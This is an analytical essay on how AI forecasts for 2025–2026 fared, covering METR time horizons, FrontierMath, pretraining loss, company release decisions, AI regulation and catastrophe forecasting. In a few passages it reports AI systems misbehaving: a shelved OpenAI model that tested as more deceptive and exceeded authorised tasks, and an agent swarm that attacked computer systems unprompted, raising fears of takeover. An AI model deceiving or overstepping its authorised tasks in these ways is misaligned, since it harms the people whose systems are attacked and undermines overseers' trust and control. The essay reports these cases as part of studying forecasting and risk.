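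The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-Bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Computing power mostly kept pace with the prediction, although the largest single training run had probably not grown.

Time horizons grew about as fast as predicted or much more slowly, depending on which version of the prediction one uses. They grew 1.04 times as fast as in the model behind the scenario, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve the AI Futures Project first published, which contained an error. Probably few people checked the curve against the model, and anyone who quoted it passed on a faster forecast than the AI Futures Project intended.

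### How long a task can AI complete?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, hires skilled programmers to do a set of software tasks and records how long they take. Each model then tries the same tasks several times, and METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time aNd person needs for the task. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is shorter because it requires more reliable success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. This is the time a person would need, and the model usually finishes several times faster.

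METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated a doubling every three and a half months for models released since 2024, or roughly tenfold growth a year. Forecasters had to choose between the two rates.

Ajeya Cotra, who placed third in the AI Digest survey, chose a number between them. The best 50% horizon in January 2026 was about five hours, and she expected it to reach 24 hours by December (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). She gave a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40. Then METR measured Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 12 hours. The measurement was very rough (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours), but in March she raised her guess for December to more than 100 hours.

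A larger group made the same kind of error that spring. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In the eighth round, which ran from 20 April to 11 May, it asked them to forecast the longest 80% horizon any model would reach by the end of 2026. The longest so far was 1.5 hours. LEAP's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

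The median expert's forecast implies growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between late April and the end of December, or one doubling every seven months, which matches the old trend almost exactly. At the faster rate, the horizon would have reached about eight hours by then. The same experts' median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, the upper end of Cotra's January range. If the old and new tasks are comparable, her March guess of more than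 100 hours now looks too high.

They may not be comparable. METR had warned in May that its previous tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and most of the human times in the new set are estimates. Earlier changes to the tasks also moved the trend. When METR (2026) expanded its set in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89, even though no model had changed. That raises the implied growth over a year from about 10 times to about 17 times.

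The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the trend allowing for uncertainty in the human task times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But if those times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as programmers typically differ from one another, every horizon would be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

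A subtler problem with extending the trend is that some tenfold increases in time horizon are much easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models crossed this easier range in roughly 2023 and 2024, which may have contributed to the apparent speed-up in those years but can't explain why horizons have kept doubling quickly since.

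A forecaster can get the time horizon right and still be wrong about how well models do ordinary work. METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. In the November update, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), using data published by OpenAI and Google, that horizons on their employees' real tasks are far shorter. He finds that estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times OpenAI's internal 80% horizon and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives the internal figures as about 16 and 9 minutes. Naam's comparison covers messier work than METR set out to measure, so it counts more against careless use of the chart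 than against the chart itself.

### Mathematics

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI progress, checked his own and other people's forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most over the previous 18 months. AI experts had come closer but had also underestimated it. Company leaders had expected progress to be slightly too fast, and events they expected within six months generally took between six and eighteen.

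In August 2025, Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, forecast that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026. A more accurate forecast was possible, because months before Todd made his, the AI Digest respondents had given a median of 40% for the end of 2025.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. The problem is one of seven famous questions in mathematics that each carry a million-dollar prize, and the announcement surprised nearly everyone. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which the median forecast of over 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a problem of that kind in about 2054. His own estimate was a 7% chance by the end of 2027. A forecast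 from the summer of 2026 still gave only about a 5% chance for that year.

If the question resolves yes, the 5% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.90, close to the worst possible. AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems by October, so the forecasters had misjudged the whole field. One miss alone would be weak evidence of that, because events with a 5% chance happen one time in twenty. Todd had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding something new.

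Forecasts had little chance to affect this outcome. OpenAI's researchers might have chosen to work on a famous problem because people doubted that AI could solve it, but that wouldn't have made the mathematics easier.

### A sudden change in training loss

A language model first learns by predicting text, a stage called pretraining. At each point it gives a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss.

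In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same portion of its own computer code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the losses are in natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct continuation rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

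Someone who had seen OpenAI's numbers in January and extended the trend would have been badly wrong. Reactions to the forecast need not have caused the error, since OpenAI kept the numbers private until November and there was hardly a public forecast to react to. Even a good forecaster can get a weather-like question wrong if the trend changes.

Other measures didn't change so abruptly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, even though the models became far more useful. Most of that progress came after pretraining, when developers used reinforcement learning to reward models for good answers. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to Lorica (2026), *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. General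 capability indexes show no matching break in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR researchers' hypothesis that this is because models differ in how well they use extra output.

The break may also partly reflect how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges using only a small amount of text. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the change.

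The pseudonymous gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI's loss has been falling quickly for a fairly mundane reason. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If this is right, OpenAI was catching up, and its loss should fall more slowly once it has used up the backlog. If AI systems are now finding better training methods, loss could keep falling as fast or faster. Two more years of data from several developers would probably show which explanation is right, but forecasters have to decide now how much weight to give each.

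Publishing the figures could make future loss more reflexive. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on loss and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with his company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomes shared measures but points out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. A developer close to the limit could put more effort into that stage, as Lorica also notes. Its models would then keep improving without a change in loss, and forecasters could no longer rely on the past relation between loss and capability.

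### Why the forecasts were too low

Reactions to forecasts seem unlikely to have caused more than a small part of the error. Optimistic forecasts may have attracted enough money to speed progress up, but then computing power should have grown faster than forecasters expected. The AI Futures Project estimated that its growth in 2025 was mostly on pace with an already aggressive scenario, not ahead of it. Investors also had too little time to build much in response to the forecasts.

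A better explanation is that the trend sped up and forecasters were slow to believe it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of general capability had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The acceleration began at about the time reasoning models appeared. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), three of four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Todd says many of his forecasts were halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the LEAP experts' figure for time horizons matches the old trend.

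This caution was reasonable at first, because METR's early evidence for faster growth rested on six models and short runs of fast progress often end. But a forecast halfway between two trends is likely to be wrong whichever one continues. A horizon of five hours would grow to about 16 hours after a year of doubling every seven months, or to about 54 hours after a year of doubling every three and a half months. A forecaster who can't tell which rate will hold should give substantial probability to both figures, rather than most of it to something like 30 hours.

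Todd also blames his habit of thinking in percentage points. When a benchmark is very hard, going from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. Someone who forecasts a gain of two points a year will greatly underestimate how fast the score rises once models begin to solve the problems.

The record probably looks more one-sided than it is, because people remember a benchmark beaten years ahead of schedule better than one where scores rose slightly less than expected. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought it plausible that AI would reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5 fell far short. Forecasters also overestimated SWE-Bench Verified scores and public concern, and most correctly expected little effect on employment or GDP by now. Still, these few slow results don't cancel the misses on FrontierMath,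 revenue and mathematical research, which were much larger.

Training models for benchmarks can't be the main reason either. Revenue beat forecasts by more than most benchmark scores did, and customers don't pay more for a model because it was trained for a test. Such training could explain why scores rose faster than usefulness, and Naam's figures fit that explanation.

AI may now be speeding up AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a METR investigation which found that capabilities at Anthropic improved about twice as fast from October 2025 to October 2026 as in the year before. The investigators think automation now accounts for most of the speedup, but the public version of their report leaves out their reasons for thinking so and most of the evidence they found most informative.

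*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short pseudonymous posts begun in 2024, offers a different reading. The pace of progress roughly doubled once at OpenAI, in 2024, and once at Anthropic, in late 2025. Coding agents were too weak to have caused OpenAI's acceleration. Anthropic may simply have started large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later, in which case its progress needn't accelerate again. This is a serious alternative, and outsiders can't rule it out without the evidence METR withheld.

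AI may be accelerating its own development, with better models speeding up the research that produces still better ones. This feedback would work the same way if nobody published a forecast, so it doesn't make capability questions reflexive in the sense used here. It does make future capabilities harder to predict, because a small error in estimating the feedback grows with each round.

### The date of human-level AI

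Forecasts of human-level AI differ by decades. Half of the AI Digest respondents expected it by 2030. The median LEAP expert gave an 80% chance that it would arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert's forecast was 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median was 2047. LEAP's definition required a system that could outperform nine in ten professionals at almost all non-physical work for no more than five times the cost. AI Digest's definition seems to have included physical work as well, which would make it harder to meet, yet its respondents expected AI to meet it earlier, mainly because the survey attracted readers who already believed in rapid progress.

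The outcome of LEAP's question also depends on the forecasters themselves, because the question settles when more than half of the panel's members agree that such a system exists. A member who has publicly predicted 2050 may be reluctant to agree in 2032 that one exists. The panel may have different members by then, which would reduce the problem but make the outcome depend on who joins.

A date decades away gives people time to react to a forecast. A forecast that human-level AI will arrive by 2032 may lead investors to fund more data centres, which would bring the date forward, but it may also lead legislators to restrict the largest training runs, which would push it back. Nobody has measured which response is stronger, so a forecaster can be fairly confident that forecasts affect the answer to the 2050 question without knowing whether publishing a date of 2032 would make human-level AI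 arrive earlier or later.

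## Forecasting what AI companies and governments will decide

Forecasters ask when an AI company will release its next model, how dangerous it will declare the model to be, whether it will pause training, and whether a government will restrict exports or pass a new law. A single chief executive or minister can settle some of these questions quickly, for example by postponing a model or stopping its export. Some of the people who make these decisions read forecasts about AI. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), US Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*.

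### How many people decide

Suppose a forecast persuades one person that a model should be delayed. If she is a chief executive who decides alone, her company delays it. If she sits on a board of five and the other four are equally likely to vote either way, her vote changes the result only when they split two against two, which happens 37.5% of the time. In a legislature with 101 members who vote independently and with the same even odds, one changed vote changes the result about 8% of the time, and it hardly ever does if members vote with their parties.

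A forecast can therefore have a larger and more sudden effect when few people make the decision. A small shift in the forecast has the most effect near the number at which a decision-maker would change her mind. Outside forecasters rarely know that number, so they may not anticipate the change of mind.

Small groups are also hard to predict even when forecasts don't influence them, because individual quirks are less likely to cancel out than they are among a million voters. On a board of five directors, a single resignation can reverse a decision.

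Laws are often easier to predict than company decisions because a bill has to pass through several public stages. Companies have fewer formal stages and usually keep them secret. Suppose a bill needs the approval of a committee, two chambers and a president, and has a 70% chance at each stage it reaches. Its overall chance is 24%. If a famous forecast raises the chance in one chamber to 80%, the overall chance rises only to 27%. Anyone can also look up how far the bill has got and when the legislative session ends. If two weeks and three stages remain, it is fairly safe to forecast that the bill won't pass, and few readers could change that outcome.

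### OpenAI's risk levels

The AI Digest survey, whose benchmark forecasts were mostly close, also asked about decisions by a single company. In 2023 OpenAI published a Preparedness Framework that rated its models' dangers as low, medium, high or critical in four areas, before any safeguards. The survey asked whether OpenAI would report a higher rating in each area by the end of 2025. Epoch AI gives the results:

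| Area | Increase asked about | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Void |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |

On the three settled questions, the median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% to every question. Without the weapons question, the score would be 0.14. Three questions about one company are too few to measure forecasting skill, and whether these forecasts did better than answering 50% depends on how the organisers settled the weapons question.

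The weapons question could have been settled differently. When OpenAI replaced its framework for rating risks in April 2025, it had already rated its Deep Research system medium for cybersecurity and its o3-mini model medium for autonomy, which answered two of the questions. But the new framework tracked biological and chemical dangers differently and didn't track persuasion at all. In May, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) announced in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that they would mark both remaining questions "ambiguous". Epoch AI nevertheless counts the weapons question as a yes in its final table, and judges that GPT-5.2 seems to have met the old definition of high risk.

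The same question also appeared on the forecasting site Metaculus as *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024). Nine forecasters put the chance at 40% in mid-2025. In July 2026 the page showed a 10% chance and still had no result.

Many survey respondents misjudged the weapons question because the definition of high risk had two parts. A model qualified if it could help an expert develop a new kind of threat, or if it could give meaningful help to anyone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course. Respondents argued that models would struggle to invent new threats, and as far as Epoch AI knows, they were right. But they underestimated how much models could help beginners, which was enough to qualify. Epoch AI thinks some may also have expected OpenAI to play down the danger. This could explain only a small part of the error, because the same reasoning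 would have applied to the other areas.

### When the subject of a question controls the answer

OpenAI defined each risk level, tested its own models, decided what the results meant, and could drop a category. As far as anyone knows, no forecast led it to stop rating persuasion. It said it would handle the risk in other ways, such as restricting the use of its products in political campaigns. But a forecaster who gave a low probability because they expected the category to disappear would have earned no credit for being right.

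Void questions can also distort the record of the questions that remain. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a company's tests will justify a higher rating, and that the company drops the category half the time when they do and never otherwise. Then 20% of such questions end in yes, 20% are void and 60% end in no. Only a quarter of the settled questions end in yes, so a correct 40% forecast of the danger would look too high. Nothing shows that OpenAI dropped the persuasion category to avoid a bad rating, but a forecaster has to allow for that possibility with any company that rates itself.

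OpenAI could decide the answers to these questions without the questions being reflexive. The survey's respondents were mostly readers of a newsletter and of posts on X. The cybersecurity question in Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* had eight forecasters, who gave it a probability of 85%. OpenAI had little reason to change a rating because of either group's forecasts. By the five checks described earlier, the questions were weather-like for these forecasters. That is an inference, and it would be weaker for a heavily traded market whose price worried investors.

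Companies' promises can also be too vague to forecast. *Where Would Good Forecasts Most Help AI Governance Efforts?* began as an attempt to ask whether AI companies would break their safety commitments, but for many of the commitments it was unclear what would count as a breach. Anthropic had promised security that would make it "unlikely" for attackers without a state's backing to steal its models, but didn't define "unlikely". Google DeepMind had described protections that "may" be applied. OpenAI had promised to "focus our efforts" on the safety problems if it developed a model with critical risk.

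The essay's remedy is to count only statements that contain words such as "will" or "shall", and to read them as leniently as possible. Anthropic would then break its promise on theft only if credible reports showed that its leaders thought theft was not unlikely and then made no attempt to improve security. This would prevent some arguments, but the answer would depend heavily on whether an employee talked to a journalist. The essay also treats a commitment as broken if the company formally withdraws or weakens it. That is much easier to check, because anyone can compare the old document with the new one.

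### OpenAI shelves a model

In September 2026 OpenAI called off the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

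OpenAI gave test results, not a forecast, as the reason for its decision. For an outsider, the release was probably a weather-like question that was hard to predict because the decisive evidence was inside the company. They could have used the share of earlier releases that were delayed as a base rate, but they couldn't have known that this model would do badly in the tests.

The wording of a question about the release would also have mattered a good deal. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A forecaster who gave a high chance to "OpenAI will release a new leading model by the end of November" would have done well. Another forecaster could have had the same view of how fast OpenAI was moving and still done badly by giving the same chance to "OpenAI will release GPT-6.1 Astra".

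### Anthropic delays a training run

Anthropic gave outsiders more warning. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation and steps Anthropic had already taken, including a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining its next model.

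In September Amodei had given two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, if equally misaligned, could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

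Amodei cited both events and his own forecast. Most forecasters have to publish a forecast before it can affect a company's decisions, but a chief executive can act on one that nobody else has seen. Amodei also wrote that the size of AI risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do, rather than on a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He therefore hopes that his warning about the swarm will lead them to make choices that prevent it from coming true.

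Others were making similar forecasts. On 18 November, *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months and wanted a pause until alignment and security were much better. This probably came too late to prompt a delay that began the same month. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had caused the delay (quoted in full in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He said Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model. Together, his explanations suggest that he was responding mainly to what he had seen of AI progress and its dangers, and would probably have done much the same without anybody else's forecast.

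A forecaster who read the September essay could reasonably have raised her estimate that Anthropic would slow down, but she would have needed to be careful with the word "pause". StanislavKrym's title calls the delay a pause, while Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, calls it a delay. In the essay that announces the delay, Amodei describes "stopping or pausing AI development" as neither feasible nor desirable. The question "Will Anthropic pause training in 2026?" has no clear answer unless its author decided beforehand whether six weeks without pretraining would count.

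Anthropic delayed one training run but continued its other research, so the delay may have had little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay pushes dangerous capabilities back by a median of two or three days, which he thinks is slightly too low.

Anthropic also said that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. Lifland estimates that if this rule applied throughout a period in which AI rapidly improved itself, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model of AI progress in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence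 by 37 days. The total delay can exceed 14 days because the wait applies to each new model. But each wait delays progress by less than 14 days, because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

These estimates aren't independent, because they all come from one model, which nobody can yet test against a real period of this kind. A small estimate also suits the AI Futures Project's argument for a far longer slowdown. In July it proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland could both be right, since a delay can erase much of a company's lead without changing the date of dangerous AI very much.

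If the estimate of two or three days is roughly right, it also limits how much any forecast could have achieved by causing the delay. Forecasts can strongly affect a company's decision while hardly changing the danger that worries the forecasters.

### A withdrawal in America and a postponement in Europe

In June 2026 an American executive order called for a voluntary arrangement under which the government could examine leading AI models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

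A forecaster who relied on the wording of the order would have been surprised. The department used a power it already had, so it didn't need a vote or a new law, and the episode lasted 19 days. Procedure makes decisions predictable only when officials have to follow it. It is hard to tell from outside whether forecasts influenced the officials, especially since the administration was still refusing in November to release information about the arrangement. Vance read *AI 2027*, so a forecast did reach the top of the government, but that doesn't show it changed any decision.

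Amodei wants the government to have the power to block dangerous models, but under a well-defined procedure that prevents arbitrary and secret decisions. Lifland supports the power but thinks disputed judgement calls are unavoidable because nobody can yet measure the risks well enough. If he is right, decisions to block models will remain hard to predict even when a law sets out each step.

The European Union decided more slowly and more publicly. Under its AI Act, many duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, partly because the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July and moved the duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

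The missing standards were an existing problem that anyone could check, rather than a prediction about AI. A forecaster could also follow the proposal through the European Parliament and the member governments, and knew that the original duties would apply if they missed the August deadline. That gave them a strong reason to finish in time, though they did so with only six days to spare. It was therefore probably easier to forecast whether the postponement would happen than whether it would take effect by the end of June.

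### Does skill at technology carry over to politics?

In *Forecasting alpha is running out* ("alpha" is a finance term for the ability to beat the market), Nardo (2026) argues that people who have forecast AI well should expect to do worse from now on. In Nardo's view, they did well because they took steadily rising charts of AI progress seriously when others thought the implications sounded like science fiction. But the future of AI now depends more on politics, international relations, the economy and culture. No chart shows who will shape President Trump's views on AI, or whether tensions over Taiwan will interrupt the supply of chips.

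Nardo's main evidence is *What 2026 looks like*, an August 2021 essay in which Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, told a story of AI's next five years. ChatGPT was released more than a year later. The table compares some of the essay's claims with what happened. The grades are judgements, and several could be argued either way.

| Claim in the 2021 essay | Subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
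| Chatbots develop into AI assistants by 2026 | Technology | Right |
| AI plays the board game Diplomacy as well as experts in 2025 | Technology | Happened in late 2022 |
| Assistants grow out of AI trained to play games | Technology | Wrong |
| Revenue repays training costs within about a year, by 2023 | Business | Right |
| New factories ease the chip shortage in 2024 | Industry | Wrong |
| The US and China fight over chips with export controls by 2024 | Politics | Right, but the controls began in 2022 |
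| Kamala Harris wins an election, mentioned in passing under 2024 | Politics | Wrong |
| Countries have patchy rules on AI propaganda by 2026 | Politics | Broadly right |
| The internet splits into separate ideological territories by 2026 | Culture | Wrong |

The technical claims did better, but the pattern has more exceptions than Nardo suggests. Kokotajlo foresaw the chip conflict, a major political event, though Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* points out that he put the export limits about two years too late. One of his clearest mistakes was overestimating how quickly companies could build factories, as he agreed in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He also underestimated how many people would use chatbots.

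*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) grades 35 claims about the years 2022 to 2024. Its yearly figures add up to 19 right, 9 partly right or unclear, and 7 wrong. Its author felt that specific technical claims were generally more accurate than claims about society, but didn't count the two separately. The grading took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition.

Kokotajlo's political and cultural claims may also have done worse than his technical ones because nearly all of them were about 2024 or later. He was right on 7 of 9 claims about 2022, 5 of 10 about 2023 and 7 of 16 about 2024, so the political and cultural claims would probably have done worse even if politics were no harder to predict. To separate the two effects, we would need to compare technical and political claims about the same year.

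*AI 2027* gives Nardo some further support. It predicted that China would bring its AI companies and computing power together under central control by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete. Nardo describes the scenario's technical forecasts as roughly on track. That is generous, because the AI Futures Project itself measured slower progress in 2025 than the scenario forecast.

Nardo also argues that forecasts have become less precise because politics now matters more. The 2021 essay told a single story, whereas *AI 2027* came with wide ranges of dates, even though it forecast less far ahead and a team spent months on it. But Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 that he expected the world to diverge quickly from his story, so its precision didn't mean he was confident in it. He told Collier that *AI 2027* covers more technological changes than the earlier essay, which is another good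 reason for wider ranges.

### Reactions, data or attention

Reflexivity explains few of these mistakes. The 2021 essay received little public attention at the time, and nobody who read it could have decided the 2024 election. The export controls came earlier than Kokotajlo expected, and no one has suggested that his essay sped them up.

Propaganda is the hardest case. Kokotajlo expected a flood of AI-written propaganda, and many others gave similar warnings in 2021, which together might have led companies to take precautions. Kokotajlo's own explanation is that he had assumed technology companies would keep using moderation to favour the political left, driving their opponents to build separate platforms, but the companies largely stopped. He also told Collier that the propaganda might be as widespread as he had predicted but unnoticed, because the people who run networks of fake accounts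 don't publish their results. If so, the forecast was correct, and there is no error to attribute to reflexivity.

A lack of data probably explains more. Epoch AI suggests that respondents to the AI Digest survey predicted AI's effects in the world less accurately than benchmark results partly because they had less high-quality data to extrapolate from. Forecasters may see a new benchmark record every few weeks, but they have no earlier examples from a country when predicting its first major export controls on AI chips. A lack of data can't be the whole explanation, though, because respondents also badly underestimated AI companies' revenue, which has a past trend they could have extended.

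The other possibility is that AI forecasters have spent too little time on politics. Nardo's impression is that the AI Futures Project treats political responses as an outside input to its models and doesn't try to predict them. Metaculus' questions on OpenAI's risk levels attracted only a handful of people. Politics in general can be forecast, since superforecasters earned their name largely on political questions. *Where Would Good Forecasts Most Help AI Governance Efforts?* is sceptical that their skill extends to the AI questions that matter most for action, but proposes testing this by asking forecasters about specific laws and company decisions. One of its questions is whether, by the end of 2028, US law will require certain AI systems to be independently tested before release.

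On this evidence, long time horizons, scarce data and lack of attention probably explain most of the wrong political forecasts. Reflexivity was probably a minor cause, but it could matter more as more officials read AI forecasts. One test would be to ask experienced political forecasters and AI specialists the same questions about decisions due within six months. If the political forecasters did clearly better, the specialists' main problem would be a lack of political knowledge. If neither group did better than a forecast of no change, the more likely explanation would be that the decisions themselves are hard to predict.

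## Forecasting AI catastrophes and races between developers

Forecasters of AI catastrophe have almost no outcomes to check their forecasts against, whereas people who forecast company decisions usually find out within months whether they were right. AI has never killed a large share of humanity, and a question about 2100 will take more than seventy years to settle. Even then, as with other rare events, a single result would hardly show whether 10% or 2% had been the better forecast.

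These questions are also hard because people publish the forecasts to get a reaction. Most people who announce a high risk of AI catastrophe want somebody to reduce it, whereas weather forecasters aren't trying to prevent rain. If somebody does reduce the risk, the original forecast is no longer accurate. A forecast that a rival will soon have powerful AI can instead start the race it describes.

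The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports estimates that the LEAP panel gave in May and June. Panelists estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put it at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. The scenarios differ in how capable AI becomes, but forecasters still had to guess how governments and companies would react. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything so deadly could happen.

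### Sleepwalk bias

The philosopher Stefan Schubert thinks forecasters tend to underestimate such reactions. In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, he calls this "sleepwalk bias" because the forecasters picture people sleepwalking into disaster. Karl Marx, for instance, didn't expect the ruling classes to do enough to prevent a revolution. Others predicted that the world would run out of essential resources, but people found substitutes or new supplies.

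Schubert suggests two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how millions of people will try to stop it. Forecasters also switch between predicting what will happen and warning what will happen if nobody acts. They may have a reason to blur the two, since a plain prediction of disaster is more alarming than a conditional warning, which lets readers assume that somebody will act.

*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* describes the same temptation among climate scientists, who often sound gloomier in the popular media than in their papers. If they publicly allowed for future cuts in emissions, they might weaken the worry that drives those cuts. This explanation is plausible, but journalists also prefer to quote the gloomiest scientists.

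People do sometimes ignore a good warning. In 1989 Canadian scientists advised the government to limit the catch of northern cod to 125,000 tonnes. The government was worried about jobs and allowed 235,000. Three years later the stock had collapsed, and the government had to close the fishery. Schubert claims only that people expect such cases more often than they happen, and he warns against using his claim as an excuse to neglect existential risks. A comforting forecast can also defeat itself, if it persuades people that precautions are unnecessary.

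Nobody has checked a fair sample of past warnings to see how often people responded in time. Such a sample would be hard to assemble because we remember the warnings that came before famous disasters and forget many of the others. Schubert's examples are mostly slow dangers that people could watch approaching. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* expresses doubt that a small AI disaster would prompt politicians to act in time to prevent a large one. If AI improved quickly or hid its intentions, people might see little of the danger approaching, so past successes are only a modest reason to lower an estimate of AI risk.

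### The year 2000 problem

Schubert counts the year 2000 computer problem as a disaster that people prevented. A sceptic about AI risk, in a study described below, cited it as a typical scare raised by people who spend too much time imagining disasters. Although they agree about what happened, they can't both be right about how dangerous the problem was.

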